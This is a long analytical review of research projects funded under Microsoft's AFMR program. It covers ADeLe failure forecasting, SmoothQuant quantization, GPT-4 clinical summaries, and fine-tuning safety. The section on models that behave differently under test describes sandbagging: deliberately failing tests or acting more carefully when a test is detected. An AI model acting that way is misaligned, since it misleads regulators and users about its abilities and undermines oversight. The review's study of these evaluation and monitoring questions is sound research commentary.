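One of the paper's examples is a classic test of whether someone understands false beliefs. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The test might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

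Zhou and colleagues designed each scale so that about a tenth as many people could meet the demand at each step up. For knowledge, they also matched levels 1 to 5 to stages of education, from elementary school to graduate school. These two rules are hard to reconcile, so the levels are best read as rough steps. The first rule implies that only about one person in 100 could answer a question at level 3, which is supposed to be high-school knowledge.

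GPT-4o rated each task. For each scale, it received the task and a rubric describing the six levels, with three examples of each, and reasoned step by step before giving a number. Each task needs 18 ratings, so forecasting whether a model will answer a short question correctly could take more compute than answering it.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 items, with three people rating each item, and settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is generally considered good. The people's agreement with one another before they conferred averaged 0.83. All five co-wrote the paper and knew what the scales were for, so outsiders might agree less.

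### From test results to an ability

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on 16,108 questions drawn from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The models included GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, five sizes of Llama 3, and four small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, the researchers used only questions that demanded at least as much of that knowledge as of anything else. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of questions the model answered correctly at each level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which the curve falls to 50%. The largest Llama model's ability was 4.3, so it should answer about half of such questions correctly at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

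A model's ability score is more stable than its average score. Llama got 62% of these science questions right. If the test contained 500 copies of every level-5 question, Llama's average would drop below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3.

The ability scores are less reliable for the strongest models. Some are above 5, which means the model's predicted success rate falls to 50% only at a difficulty beyond the hardest questions in the test. The researchers assume that success falls to zero at level 20 and give this assumed point half of the total weight when fitting the curve, so an ability score of 7 depends heavily on that assumption.

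The ratings also help explain why benchmark names can mislead. A civil service exam that supposedly tests logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities, and several tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty. Microsoft Research notes that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

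### One task and two models

Suppose a nurse wants a model to work out a drug dose from a patient's notes. The ratings below are invented, and the example uses only three of the 18 scales.

| | Quantitative reasoning | Applied-science knowledge | Finding relevant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand of the task | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Ability of model P | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Ability of model Q | 4 | 5 | 4 |

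The two models have the same average ability, 4.3, but P falls two levels short on medical knowledge. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) give a simple formula for turning such gaps into a forecast. Each scale first gets a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − demand)))

P's scores are 0.95, 0.12 and 0.95, and Q's are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88. One version of the formula takes the geometric mean of each set, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. Without the formula's extra term for lucky guesses, P gets 0.48 and Q gets 0.78, so the nurse should use Q.

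The comparison also suggests adding a drug handbook to the prompt. If that cut the knowledge demand from 4 to 1, P's forecast would rise to 0.87.

These figures are better for ranking tasks than as literal probabilities. When all 18 scales are used, one serious gap barely lowers the forecast. If P were three levels above the demand on the other 17 scales, its predicted chance of success would still be 0.85 with the same gap in medical knowledge. In tests of this version, the forecasts differed from real success rates by about 21 percentage points on average.

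For their main results, the researchers instead used a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. They trained one for each model on its graded answers, so that it learned which combinations of demands tend to make that model fail. Each forest uses the 18 ratings and the chance of guessing wrong, but not the ability profile. Its forecasts are more accurate than those based on the profile, though the profile helps to explain failures.

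### How accurate the forecasts are

Zhou and colleagues report accuracy mainly as AUROC, the chance that a task the model gets right receives a higher forecast than one it gets wrong. Random forecasts score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1. The averages below give more weight to more accurate models. "New tasks" and "new benchmarks" are ones the researchers kept out of the predictor's training.

| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
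|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The question's words, as averaged embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

ADeLe's predicted success rates also differed from the actual rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

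The last row of the table, from the 2026 supplement, shows the results when the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. ADeLe's detailed ratings do much better than this single number on familiar tasks, but their lead shrinks to 0.05 on new benchmarks. For the two largest of the DeepSeek-trained models, the single rating did slightly better. Much of ADeLe's predictive power on unfamiliar material seems to come from general difficulty, though a difficulty rating can't show why a model will fail.

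Averages also don't show that failures are harder to predict for some kinds of model than others. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, down from 0.85 on familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute o1's lower score to the small number of very hard questions and the limited variety of the benchmarks. More data may fix this, but reasoning models like o1 now matter more than models like GPT-4o.

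Microsoft Research reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks in its article. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which applies to familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions.

### Knowing when not to rely on a model

Predicting failures can improve safety because an operator who knows in advance that a model will probably fail can give the task to a better model or to a person before any harm is done. People need help making these predictions. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance.

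A rough calculation shows what o1's 0.71 would mean in practice. Suppose o1 would get 840 of 1,000 unfamiliar tasks right, and the operator accepts sending a fifth of those 840 to a human reviewer unnecessarily. If the forecasts for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the reviewer would also receive about 76 of the 160 failures, leaving 84 without review. This is a useful filter, but it should not be the only check on drug doses.

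ADeLe also measures less than the Valencia project set out to. It predicts only whether an answer is correct, so a correct answer to a dangerous question counts as a success. The project is safety work by its stated aim, since it includes a plan for oversight, but ADeLe is closer to general evaluation with a use in safety. Zhou and colleagues leave scales for safety and fairness to future work.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring what a model tends to do (its propensities) as well as what it can do. It also uses ADeLe's ratings to train predictors that estimate risk before the model answers. In the forum post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of ADeLe's co-authors considers extending the method to propensities particularly promising for testing alignment and control, but acknowledges a likely personal bias in the method's favor.

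### Small models as overseers

Some evidence supports using small models to monitor larger ones. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by some of the same researchers, in which a smaller language model learned to predict a larger one's results. It rejected nearly half of the larger model's failures.

A newer test in the supplement used Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-4o to rate the tasks. The average AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.80 on familiar tasks, and from 0.75 to 0.71 on new benchmarks. A small model can apparently identify what makes a task hard even if it can't solve the task.

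The predictor still had to learn from graded answers, so someone already had to know the correct ones. Scalable oversight is hardest when nobody knows the correct answer. The researchers also chose questions with clear answers and removed many that looked ambiguous or hard to grade, though real requests are often both.

### Ratings made by a model

Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater barely changed the accuracy, so the method doesn't depend on one company's model. But GPT-4o was also one of the models under test. If it misjudged the difficulty of the questions it got wrong, the forecasts would be least reliable on those questions, which matter most for predicting failures.

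The supplement tests for this by comparing GPT-4o's disagreements with the human ratings against its failures. The average correlation was −0.06, close to zero. Correlations on individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38, a wider range than expected by chance with about 50 items per scale, but in no consistent direction. These results are more reassuring about the overall result than about any single scale.

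A bigger problem is that GPT-4o could rate no task higher than 5, so two tasks can share that rating even if one is far harder. The researchers propose a second rubric for such tasks, running from 5 to 10+, because a scale that stops at 5 can't show where current models begin to fail.

Asking the model to assess itself takes fewer resources. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that at least one other self-assessment usually predicted failure better than the model's stated confidence. The model's rating of how much effort a task required added the most information beyond confidence, especially for open models. These ratings need no outside rater, but they depend on the model reporting honestly.

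### Models that behave differently under test

ADeLe's predictor learns from test results, so it works only if the model behaves the same way in use. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on tests, would break that condition. Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could use the public rubrics to choose which questions a model should fail, giving a capable model the believable profile of a weaker one.

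Sandbagging would make the forecasts too cautious, which is mostly an inconvenience for an ordinary user but much worse for a regulator trying to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. A model that works more carefully when it detects a test would make the forecasts too optimistic, which could mislead both users and regulators. More questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal either problem; that would take evidence from real use, or tests that the model can't distinguish from real use.

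The researchers say developers could also use the rubrics as a safeguard, by making a model refuse questions whose demands exceed a set level. They suggest this may limit the model's abilities better than trying to make it forget what it has learned.

### Agents that work for hours

ADeLe's questions are short texts with checkable answers, and the researchers acknowledge that few of them resemble the work of agents. An agent that spends hours repairing software encounters problems that nobody could have rated at the start. It may also fail at a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. If it succeeds half the time, the best advance forecast is a 50% chance of success, and the operator still needs to know which attempts are going wrong.

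*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) focuses on the difference between recognizing a hard task and predicting whether a particular run will fail. A predictor can get a high AUROC across many tasks just by recognizing the hard ones. The study therefore also compares successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task, so task difficulty can't help the predictor.

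*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) applies a similar check to coding agents, using 3,492 runs from seven models. Its predictors use the record of an agent's first 10, 20 or 40 steps. The study compares them with scores that don't use the run, such as the model's failure rate on other problems. If a predictor can't beat those scores, the agent's record has added nothing useful to the prediction.

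ADeLe makes its forecast before the model starts, so it would count as one of the scores that don't use information from the run. It could help an operator decide which jobs to give an agent, but not when to interrupt the agent. AgentGuard, a later Valencia project under AFMR's successor program, focuses on early warnings for agents.

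## Work with other aims: cheaper models and clinical summaries

Many AFMR projects aimed to make models cheaper or apply them in another field. Song Han's group at MIT worked on SmoothQuant, a method for running large language models with about half the memory. Akshay Chaudhari's group at Stanford adapted models to summarize medical records. Neither group set out to make AI safer, but Microsoft filed SmoothQuant under the goal of aligning AI with human values, and the Stanford group studied how errors in its summaries could harm patients.

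### Storing a model in 8-bit numbers

A language model consists mostly of weights. As it processes text, each layer multiplies its weights by activations, the temporary numbers produced by the previous layer. Developers commonly store each weight and activation in 16 bits, or two bytes. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) calculate in *SmoothQuant* that GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up at least 350 gigabytes in this form, and so need five 80-gigabyte graphics processors (GPUs).

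Quantization replaces these numbers with coarser ones that need less space. With 8 bits, every value becomes a whole number between −127 and 127:

whole number = round(value / Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute value) / 127

Δ is the step between neighboring levels. If the largest value in a matrix is 64, the step is about 0.5, and anything smaller than about 0.25 rounds to zero.

This works well for weights because most of them are similar in size, but it works poorly for activations in models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters. In those models, a few channels (columns of the activation matrix) have values about 100 times as large as the rest, and a single step size has to cover them all. If one channel reaches 64 and an ordinary one reaches 0.64, the ordinary channel gets only two or three of the 256 available levels. Plain 8-bit quantization cut the average score of OPT-175B, an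 open model from Meta, on seven tests from 66.9% to 35.5%, which is close to the score from random guessing.

Giving each channel its own step size preserved accuracy in a simulation. But GPUs get their speed by multiplying and adding across all the channels in one uninterrupted operation, and can't switch step sizes partway through.

### Moving the difficulty to the weights

The outliers stay in the same channels whatever the text is about. Xiao and colleagues could therefore measure them in advance, using 512 sample sentences, and rescale the matrices before anyone used the model. They divide each activation channel by a factor s and multiply the matching row of weights by the same factor:

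Y = XW = (X · diag(s)⁻¹) · (diag(s) · W)

Here X holds the activations, W the weights and Y the layer's output, and diag(s) is a matrix with the factors along its diagonal. The factors cancel out, so until the rounding step the output is exactly what it was before. The factor for channel j is:

s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α)

The setting α controls how much of the difficulty moves to the weights. Suppose a channel has an activation maximum of 64 and a weight maximum of 1, and α is 0.5. The factor is then √64 / √1 = 8. Dividing the activations by 8 and multiplying the weights by 8 makes both maxima 8. For the ordinary channel, with an activation maximum of 0.64 and the same weight maximum, the factor is 0.8 and both maxima become 0.8.

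| | Maximum, outlying channel | Maximum, ordinary channel | Levels left for the ordinary channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations before | 64 | 0.64 | 2 or 3 |
| Weights before | 1 | 1 | 256 |
| Activations after | 8 | 0.8 | about 26 |
| Weights after | 8 | 0.8 | about 26 |

The weights lose some precision, but the activations gain ten times as many levels. An activation of 0.2 in the ordinary channel, which used to round to zero, now rounds to about 0.202.

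Setting α to 1 would even out the activations completely but move all the outliers into the weights, making the weights hard to quantize. On OPT-175B, quantization preserved accuracy only when α was between about 0.4 and 0.6. Other models needed a higher α, such as 0.75 for GLM-130B and 0.85 to 0.9 for Llama 2. The rescaling adds almost no computation when the model runs, because developers can usually build the division into the previous layer.

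### Speed, memory and later use

The fastest version of SmoothQuant scored 66.8% on the seven tests, 0.1 points below the 16-bit model. It ran up to 1.56 times as fast and used about half the memory. OPT-175B needed four GPUs instead of eight, at a similar or better speed, and a model with 530 billion parameters needed eight instead of 16.

The 1.56-times speedup is the best result for reading a prompt. When models generated answers one token at a time, the speedup was between 1.19 and 1.42 times. Still, SmoothQuant compared well with LLM.int8(), an earlier method that keeps the outliers in 16 bits. LLM.int8() was about as accurate but usually ran more slowly than an unquantized model.

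Chip and cloud companies adopted SmoothQuant quickly. According to the project's own notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, Intel added it to a compression tool in March 2023. NVIDIA, Amazon and Microsoft had added it to their own software by January 2024. AMD's *Quark ONNX Quantization Tutorial For Smooth Quant* covers its use with AMD's tools. The method is clearly easy to get, but these sources don't show how many models people run with it.

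### A method older than the program

AFMR deserves little credit for SmoothQuant. The paper first appeared in November 2022, five months before the program's launch, and Microsoft Research's project summary repeats its abstract almost word for word. The paper's acknowledgements list the Microsoft Turing Academic Program, AFMR's smaller predecessor, but not AFMR. The team published results for newer models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, in March 2024, and AFMR may have helped with those.

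The one related paper under Han's project, *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), is about tools that remove people's names from clinical records so that hospitals can share the records legally. It is not about efficiency, and Han is not an author. The researchers tested nine tools by inserting 16 sets of names, which differed by gender, race, popularity and decade, into 100 templates based on real hospital notes. Most of the tools worked significantly better for some groups than for others. On average, the tools recognized rare names of White people better than more common names of Asian people.

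This looks like a filing mistake. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, led a separate AFMR project at MIT, whose summary in Microsoft Research's *Cognition and Societal Benefits* describes this study. Two MIT researchers named Xiao each led one of the papers, which may explain the mix-up. Anyone who judged Han's project by its related paper would mistake it for work on bias.

### Does efficiency research help safety?

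Cheaper models could help outsiders study AI. Researchers can download an open model and examine its internals if they have the hardware to run it. Halving the memory a model needs may matter more to them than to a large company. The company saves money, but a university group with a single eight-GPU machine may be able to run a model that didn't fit before.

Oversight also takes computing power. If a company used a second model of the same size to check the first one's answers, it would need twice the hardware. With SmoothQuant, OPT-175B and an equally large checker would fit on the eight GPUs that OPT-175B alone used to need.

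Microsoft may have had a simpler reason for the filing, since its alignment goal includes sustainability. A model that runs on half the hardware should use less energy per answer. Xiao and colleagues mention energy costs but did not measure them. Cheaper answers may also lead people to ask for more of them, which could offset some of the savings.

The savings aren't limited to people working on safety, which weakens all these arguments. A company can use them to run a checker, but also to serve more customers or run a bigger model. Someone who wants to run an open model with its safeguards removed also needs fewer GPUs. With closed models, outside researchers gain nothing because they don't have the weights to quantize.

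Quantization could also change how safely a model behaves, which Xiao and colleagues did not test. They measured general knowledge, common sense and text prediction. They included one model trained to follow instructions, but did not check whether it still refused dangerous requests after quantization. A steady average score isn't enough to rule out a change in safety, because results on individual tests can still shift. On OPT-175B, one test score fell by 1.4 points and another rose by 2, while the average hardly changed. A developer would need to run something like TrustLLM's jailbreak and over-refusal tests before and after quantization.

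Efficiency research is a net benefit to safety only if safety researchers gain more from it than everyone else does, and nothing about SmoothQuant makes that likely. The access argument is a good reason to give safety researchers cheap computing power, but it applies just as well to faster chips. If it were enough to make something alignment research, most of computer engineering would count. The paper's stated aim is a method that "reduces hardware costs and democratizes LLMs", so SmoothQuant is capabilities research. Microsoft also filed at least one other efficiency project under alignment.

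### Adapting models to radiology reports

A radiologist usually dictates detailed findings from a scan and then condenses them into a short "impression", which other doctors rely on when deciding what to do. Chaudhari's group wanted a model to write the impression. Microsoft presented the work as one of AFMR's pilot projects.

The project summary closely follows the abstract of a paper from May 2023. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *RadAdapt*, compared five ways of adapting a model without retraining all of it:

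- a bare prompt, made up of the findings and the word "impression"
- the same prompt with a one-line instruction in front
- in-context learning, in which the prompt also includes one, two or four similar reports with their impressions
- prefix tuning, which trains a short string of numbers that goes in front of every input
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to each layer and leaves the original weights alone

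They applied these methods to five versions of T5, an open model from Google, some of which had further training on medical papers or hospital records. They scored each impression by how much its wording overlapped with the radiologist's own. A small T5 trained on hospital records scored 11.5 out of 100 with four examples in the prompt and 36.8 with LoRA. The best model overall, a larger version with LoRA, scored 38.7 after training that changed only 0.32% of its parameters.

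Such a model can do worse on scans unlike those it was trained on. One trained on CT scans of the head scored 35.0 on new head scans but 19.5 on CT scans of other parts of the body. The best model also produced false statements. In one case, a radiologist had noted that there were no earlier scans for comparison, but the model's output described the finding as "consistent with prior studies". A doctor who believed this might mistake a new problem for an old one.

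*RadAdapt* acknowledges only the US National Institutes of Health, and its experiments didn't need Azure's OpenAI models. The evidence linking it to AFMR therefore comes from Microsoft's descriptions.

### GPT-4 against physicians

The larger study that followed is much more clearly linked to AFMR. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) thank Microsoft for Azure OpenAI credits from the "Accelerate Foundation Models Academic Research" program, evidently an early name for AFMR, and from a separate cloud grant to Stanford.

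They tested eight models on four tasks: writing impressions for radiology reports, shortening patients' questions, listing the medical problems in doctors' progress notes, and turning doctor-patient conversations into treatment plans. They adapted the models by in-context learning, choosing the most similar examples for each new document, or by QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in 4 bits. This quantization made the research affordable by letting them fine-tune open models on a single GPU.

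Extra medical training did not always help. Med-Alpaca, which was trained on medical questions and answers, summarized worse than the ordinary Alpaca. GPT-3.5 did best when the prompt described it as a medical expert, and its summaries matched fewer of the medical concepts in the reference text when it was described as a wizard in Middle Earth. The best results overall came from GPT-4 with as many examples as would fit in the prompt.

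Ten physicians then compared GPT-4's summaries with ones by medical experts, without knowing which was which. Five radiologists judged the summaries of radiology reports, and five hospital physicians judged those of patient questions and progress notes. Each saw 100 pairs per task and decided which summary was more complete, which had less false information and which had less unimportant material. The researchers left out the conversations because they were too long to read in bulk.

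Across all ratings, the physicians preferred GPT-4's summary 36% of the time, preferred the expert's 19% of the time, and rated the two equal 45% of the time. The next table gives the average ratings on a scale from −10 to 10, where positive numbers favor GPT-4.

| Task | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Patient questions | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
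| Progress notes | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

GPT-4's clearest lead was in completeness. The two kinds of summary were about equally long, so length doesn't explain this lead. GPT-4's lead in correctness on progress notes was small enough to be due to chance.

The title's claim that models can "outperform" experts is a bit strong for these results. GPT-4's summary was at least as good as the expert's 81% of the time, but the expert's was at least as good as GPT-4's 64% of the time. Doctors had also written many of the expert summaries during routine care, probably in a hurry and for colleagues who knew the patient. All ten judges are co-authors of the paper. The blind comparison reduces the risk of bias, but outside physicians would have been more convincing.

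### Errors and possible harm

Van Veen and colleagues sorted false information in the summaries into three types.

| Type of error | GPT-4 | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading something ambiguous | 6% | 9% |
| Getting a stated fact wrong | 2% | 4% |
| Adding something the text doesn't support | 5% | 12% |

For example, an expert misread one patient's "diabetes and neuropathy" as diabetic neuropathy, which is nerve damage caused by diabetes. In another case, an expert's summary wrongly included a urinary tract infection, and the physician judging it assumed that GPT-4 had made the error.

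The 12% figure for experts may be unfair to them. A radiologist who writes an impression has seen the scan and perhaps the patient's history, while GPT-4 had only the findings, so what the radiologist writes may be true even if the findings don't support it. The radiologists who reviewed impressions for *RadAdapt* reported that the originals sometimes contained information missing from the findings. The physicians in the later study were told to ignore references to earlier scans, but that would not cover everything else a radiologist might know.

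The harm analysis covered 27 radiology reports and 44 progress notes for which the physicians had seen a difference in completeness or correctness. The researchers asked how badly a patient could be hurt, and how likely that was, if a hospital used the worse summary instead of the better one. They put the likelihood of harm at 14% and its extent at 22% for the expert summaries, compared with 12% and 16% for GPT-4's.

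These figures compare the two summaries with each other. The researchers assumed that similar summaries did no harm, so a tumor that both GPT-4 and the expert missed counted as zero harm. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the sample. The paper describes them as shares of all the samples, but the two figures for extent add up to 38%, and the 71 pairs are 35.5% of the 200 reports and notes. The analysis makes it plausible that GPT-4's errors were no worse than the experts', but it is too small and indirect to show that the summaries were safe to use.

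### Later evidence on clinical summaries

*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies, including the Stanford study, and disputed the claim that models outperform experts. Half of the studies relied on the same collection of US hospital records, which was the source of the Stanford study's progress notes. Only two studies had tested a model on data from outside its development, and none had checked for bias. Only one, probably the Stanford study, had analyzed risks to patients.

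Research has continued since, with mixed results:

- *Improving Automatic Summarization of Radiology Reports through Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a stage of training on radiology text before the fine-tuning, and reports better accuracy than existing models.
- *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, from October 2026, compares summaries of a published consensus on knee rehabilitation, which is an easier thing to summarize than a messy patient record.
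- *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting such studies, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models should write better summaries. But published rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, which suggests that researchers are measuring different things. A hospital therefore can't rely on a published rate and has to test a model on its own records.

### Patient safety and AI safety

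The Stanford study arguably contributes to AI safety. A false statement in a medical summary is unintended behavior that can hurt someone. Van Veen and colleagues looked for such statements, classified them and, unlike most benchmarks, assessed the harm they could do. The automatic scores commonly used for summaries correlated only weakly with the physicians' judgments, at about 0.2, so a developer who relied on them could easily miss a dangerous omission. Comparing the model with the people who do the job now is also useful, because a hospital that rejects the model will keep using human summaries, which also contain errors.

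Van Veen and colleagues' study mainly aimed to save doctors time on paperwork. It measured errors but didn't test a way to reduce them. The researchers suggest having a person or a second model check the summaries, but leave that to others. If GPT-4 does make fewer mistakes than a busy doctor, patients will be safer, as they would be with a better scanner, but this wouldn't help anyone control a model that was trying to mislead them.

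If doctors use the summaries, omissions could also go unnoticed, a risk the study was not designed to detect. A doctor who writes a summary has to read the record first, but a doctor who is given a model's summary may read only that. The physicians in the study compared finished texts and did not use them to treat patients. Van Veen and colleagues call for studies in real clinics.

Judging by its stated aim, the Stanford project is therefore an application that includes a useful safety analysis. Mihaela van der Schaar's AFMR project at the University of Cambridge, listed under the same theme, dealt with similar text, but its purpose was safety. According to Microsoft Research, it would build a system to detect hallucinations in medical text written by AI.

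## What researchers could and could not do with this access

Researchers can build and test a hallucination detector like van der Schaar's using only a model's text output, while other safety research needs more. AFMR's grantees could use OpenAI's models only through an API, but they could run and modify open models such as Llama 2 themselves.

| Kind of research | What it needs | OpenAI's models under AFMR | Open models |
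|---|---|---|---|
| Testing behavior | Many prompts and their replies | Yes, behind Microsoft's filters | Yes |
| Studying fine-tuning | Control over training data and method | Older models only | Yes |
| Interpretability | Weights and activations | No | Yes |
| Evaluation before release | Early access | No | No |

AFMR served tests of behavior best. A study like the one on caste and hiring needs only prompts, replies and someone to judge them.

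Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from its internals, so researchers need access to them. Yulia Kumar of Kean University planned to attack GPT-4-Turbo with altered text and images. According to Microsoft, her project would also examine the model's attention mechanisms "if accessible", but they weren't. Kai Shu's project lists a paper on attacking a model's safety training through activation steering, which means changing the model's activations while it runs. This also requires access to the model's internals.

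Early access matters because a finding made before a model's release can still delay it. OpenAI gave some outsiders early access to GPT-4, and *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks them by name. They include José Hernández-Orallo and Lexin Zhou, who later developed ADeLe. But OpenAI chose those testers, and it released GPT-4 before AFMR began.

### The New York University project

Mengye Ren's team at New York University needed control over training because its project was about whether a model stays safe when customers fine-tune it on their own data. The team expected a safety review after fine-tuning to help.

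*Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges partial support from AFMR. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, and the older GPT-2 on data that included unsafe examples. The models readily learned the unsafe content, but when the researchers then fine-tuned them on safer examples, they forgot that content more than they forgot the rest.

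This only half supports the idea of a review afterward. The extra safety training removed much of the unsafe behavior, but it also made the models worse at the customer's task, and bias returned in later rounds of fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues therefore used forgetting to find the bad data instead. Their method, ForgetFilter, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on all the customer's data.
2. Fine-tune it again on safe examples.
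3. Measure how much it has forgotten each of the customer's examples, and discard those it forgot most.
4. Go back to the original model and fine-tune it on what is left.

In one comparison, ForgetFilter cut the toxicity score by 75% relative to no protection. The score was also 62% lower than with self-correction, which prompts the model to avoid harmful answers. ForgetFilter requires two extra rounds of training to sort the data.

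Researchers could not have done this study with GPT-4 under the grant, and a fine-tunable OpenAI model might not have worked either. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning on its own service in 2023, it screened customers' training data for unsafe examples, which this study needed. The screening is sensible protection for ordinary customers, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to learn what happens when unsafe examples get through.

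A second paper from Ren's group, *Reawakening knowledge* (2024), examined the models' internals more closely. The researchers trained networks repeatedly on the same documents in the same order. A network normally forgets a document while it trains on others, but these networks began to recover a document shortly before it appeared again. To find out why, they compared gradients (the adjustments that training makes), weights and activations. In one model with a billion parameters, the last layer's weights moved along a helix, making one turn for each pass through the documents.

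*Reawakening knowledge* should interest anyone who relies on a model having forgotten something, though it isn't a safety paper. It acknowledges AFMR for Azure computing credits. For this kind of work, the grant provided useful computing power, which has little to do with access to GPT-4.

Neither paper shows how GPT-4 would behave. Anticipatory recovery appeared only in networks that were wide and deep enough, so at least some findings depend on model size, and results from a small open model may not apply to a much larger closed one.

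Other researchers have continued the work on fine-tuning. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses a safety classifier to score each part of a training answer as the answer unfolds. The method can therefore treat the safe and unsafe parts of one answer differently, whereas ForgetFilter keeps or discards whole examples.

### Models that changed or disappeared

The fall 2023 call promised fine-tuning of the GPT-3 series, but Microsoft was already withdrawing those models. On 6 July, seven weeks before the call, Microsoft blogger keijik (2023) wrote in *Announcing Updates to Azure OpenAI Service Models* that the fine-tunable GPT-3 models would be unavailable to new customers from that day. The list of models to be retired also included two Codex models, although the call offered Codex too.

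On 16 October, AliciaFrame (2023) announced in *Fine Tuning* that customers could fine-tune replacement models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two successors to GPT-3. Unless Microsoft made an exception, a grantee who was new to Azure and started on schedule had no OpenAI model to fine-tune for about the first three weeks. GPT-4 fine-tuning reached public preview only in 2024, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*.

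Microsoft changed the default version of GPT-4 partway through the grant period. Its *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* dates the switch to 30 November 2023. Deployments set to update automatically had all moved to the new version by 3 December. A researcher who overlooked that setting could have tested one version in November and another in December, and mistaken the difference between them for a research finding.

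The old GPT-3 models shut down for everyone on 14 June 2024. Requests to them now return errors, so nobody can rerun a study of them on Azure to check its results or try a new measure. A business may hardly notice if the replacement works better, but a scientist who wants to replicate an experiment needs the old model. If a model is open, the scientist can keep a copy of the file.

### Filters between the researcher and the model

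Microsoft combines OpenAI's models on Azure with its own content filters and abuse detection, so a researcher who tests a model's behavior there is testing the model and the filters together.

In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), an audit of safety policies, researchers sent OpenAI's o4-mini the question "How do I hunt down a human?" Azure's filter blocked it before the model produced anything, and the researchers recorded this as a refusal by the provider. That label is right for measuring whether a user could get a dangerous answer, but it doesn't show whether o4-mini had learned to refuse.

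Filters also interfere with research on harmless topics. *IRONIC* (2025) is about detecting sarcasm in captioned images. The researchers had set Azure's filter to block only highly severe content, yet either the filter or GPT-4o rejected more than 50 images. They reran those images through OpenAI's own API, which kept the test set complete but mixed results from two services.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for workplace agents, handles the problem better. It counts a block by the vendor's filter as the agent stopping, because a company using the model would get the same result. It also reports scores without the blocked runs, and no model's safety rank changes. The blocks came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the problem is no longer limited to Azure.

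Customers need Microsoft's permission to turn the filters off. *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* reserved changes to filters and abuse monitoring for "managed" customers, those with a Microsoft account team. Customers could also use the service only for purposes they had declared. That rule suits a company with one product better than a researcher whose questions change as results come in. AFMR grantees may have had help from Microsoft Research, but the published grant terms don't guarantee them unfiltered models.

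By 2026 Microsoft had dropped the registration requirement for most models and let every customer adjust how strict the filters are. Customers still need approval to switch the filters off, even partly, and only managed customers and those in an eligible program can get it.

Mackie (2023) reported in *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* that Azure stored prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, unless Microsoft had approved an exemption. A researcher without an exemption who tested an unpublished attack therefore left a copy of it with the company that sold the product.

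### What safety testers had permission to do

AFMR grantees had to accept Azure's code of conduct, which can conflict with safety research. An early version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* prohibits hateful, sexually graphic and deceptive content in both prompts and replies. Caste is one of the grounds it lists under hate speech. Read literally, this version would have prohibited generating the hiring conversations or the false news stories on Azure.

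That version has no exception for safety testing. It mentions GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, so the first grantees from the open call probably started work without a written exception. Microsoft can't have meant the ban to cover everything, because it funded Somak Aditya's project on jailbreaks and hateful responses. Still, an unwritten understanding gives researchers little protection if the company later changes its mind.

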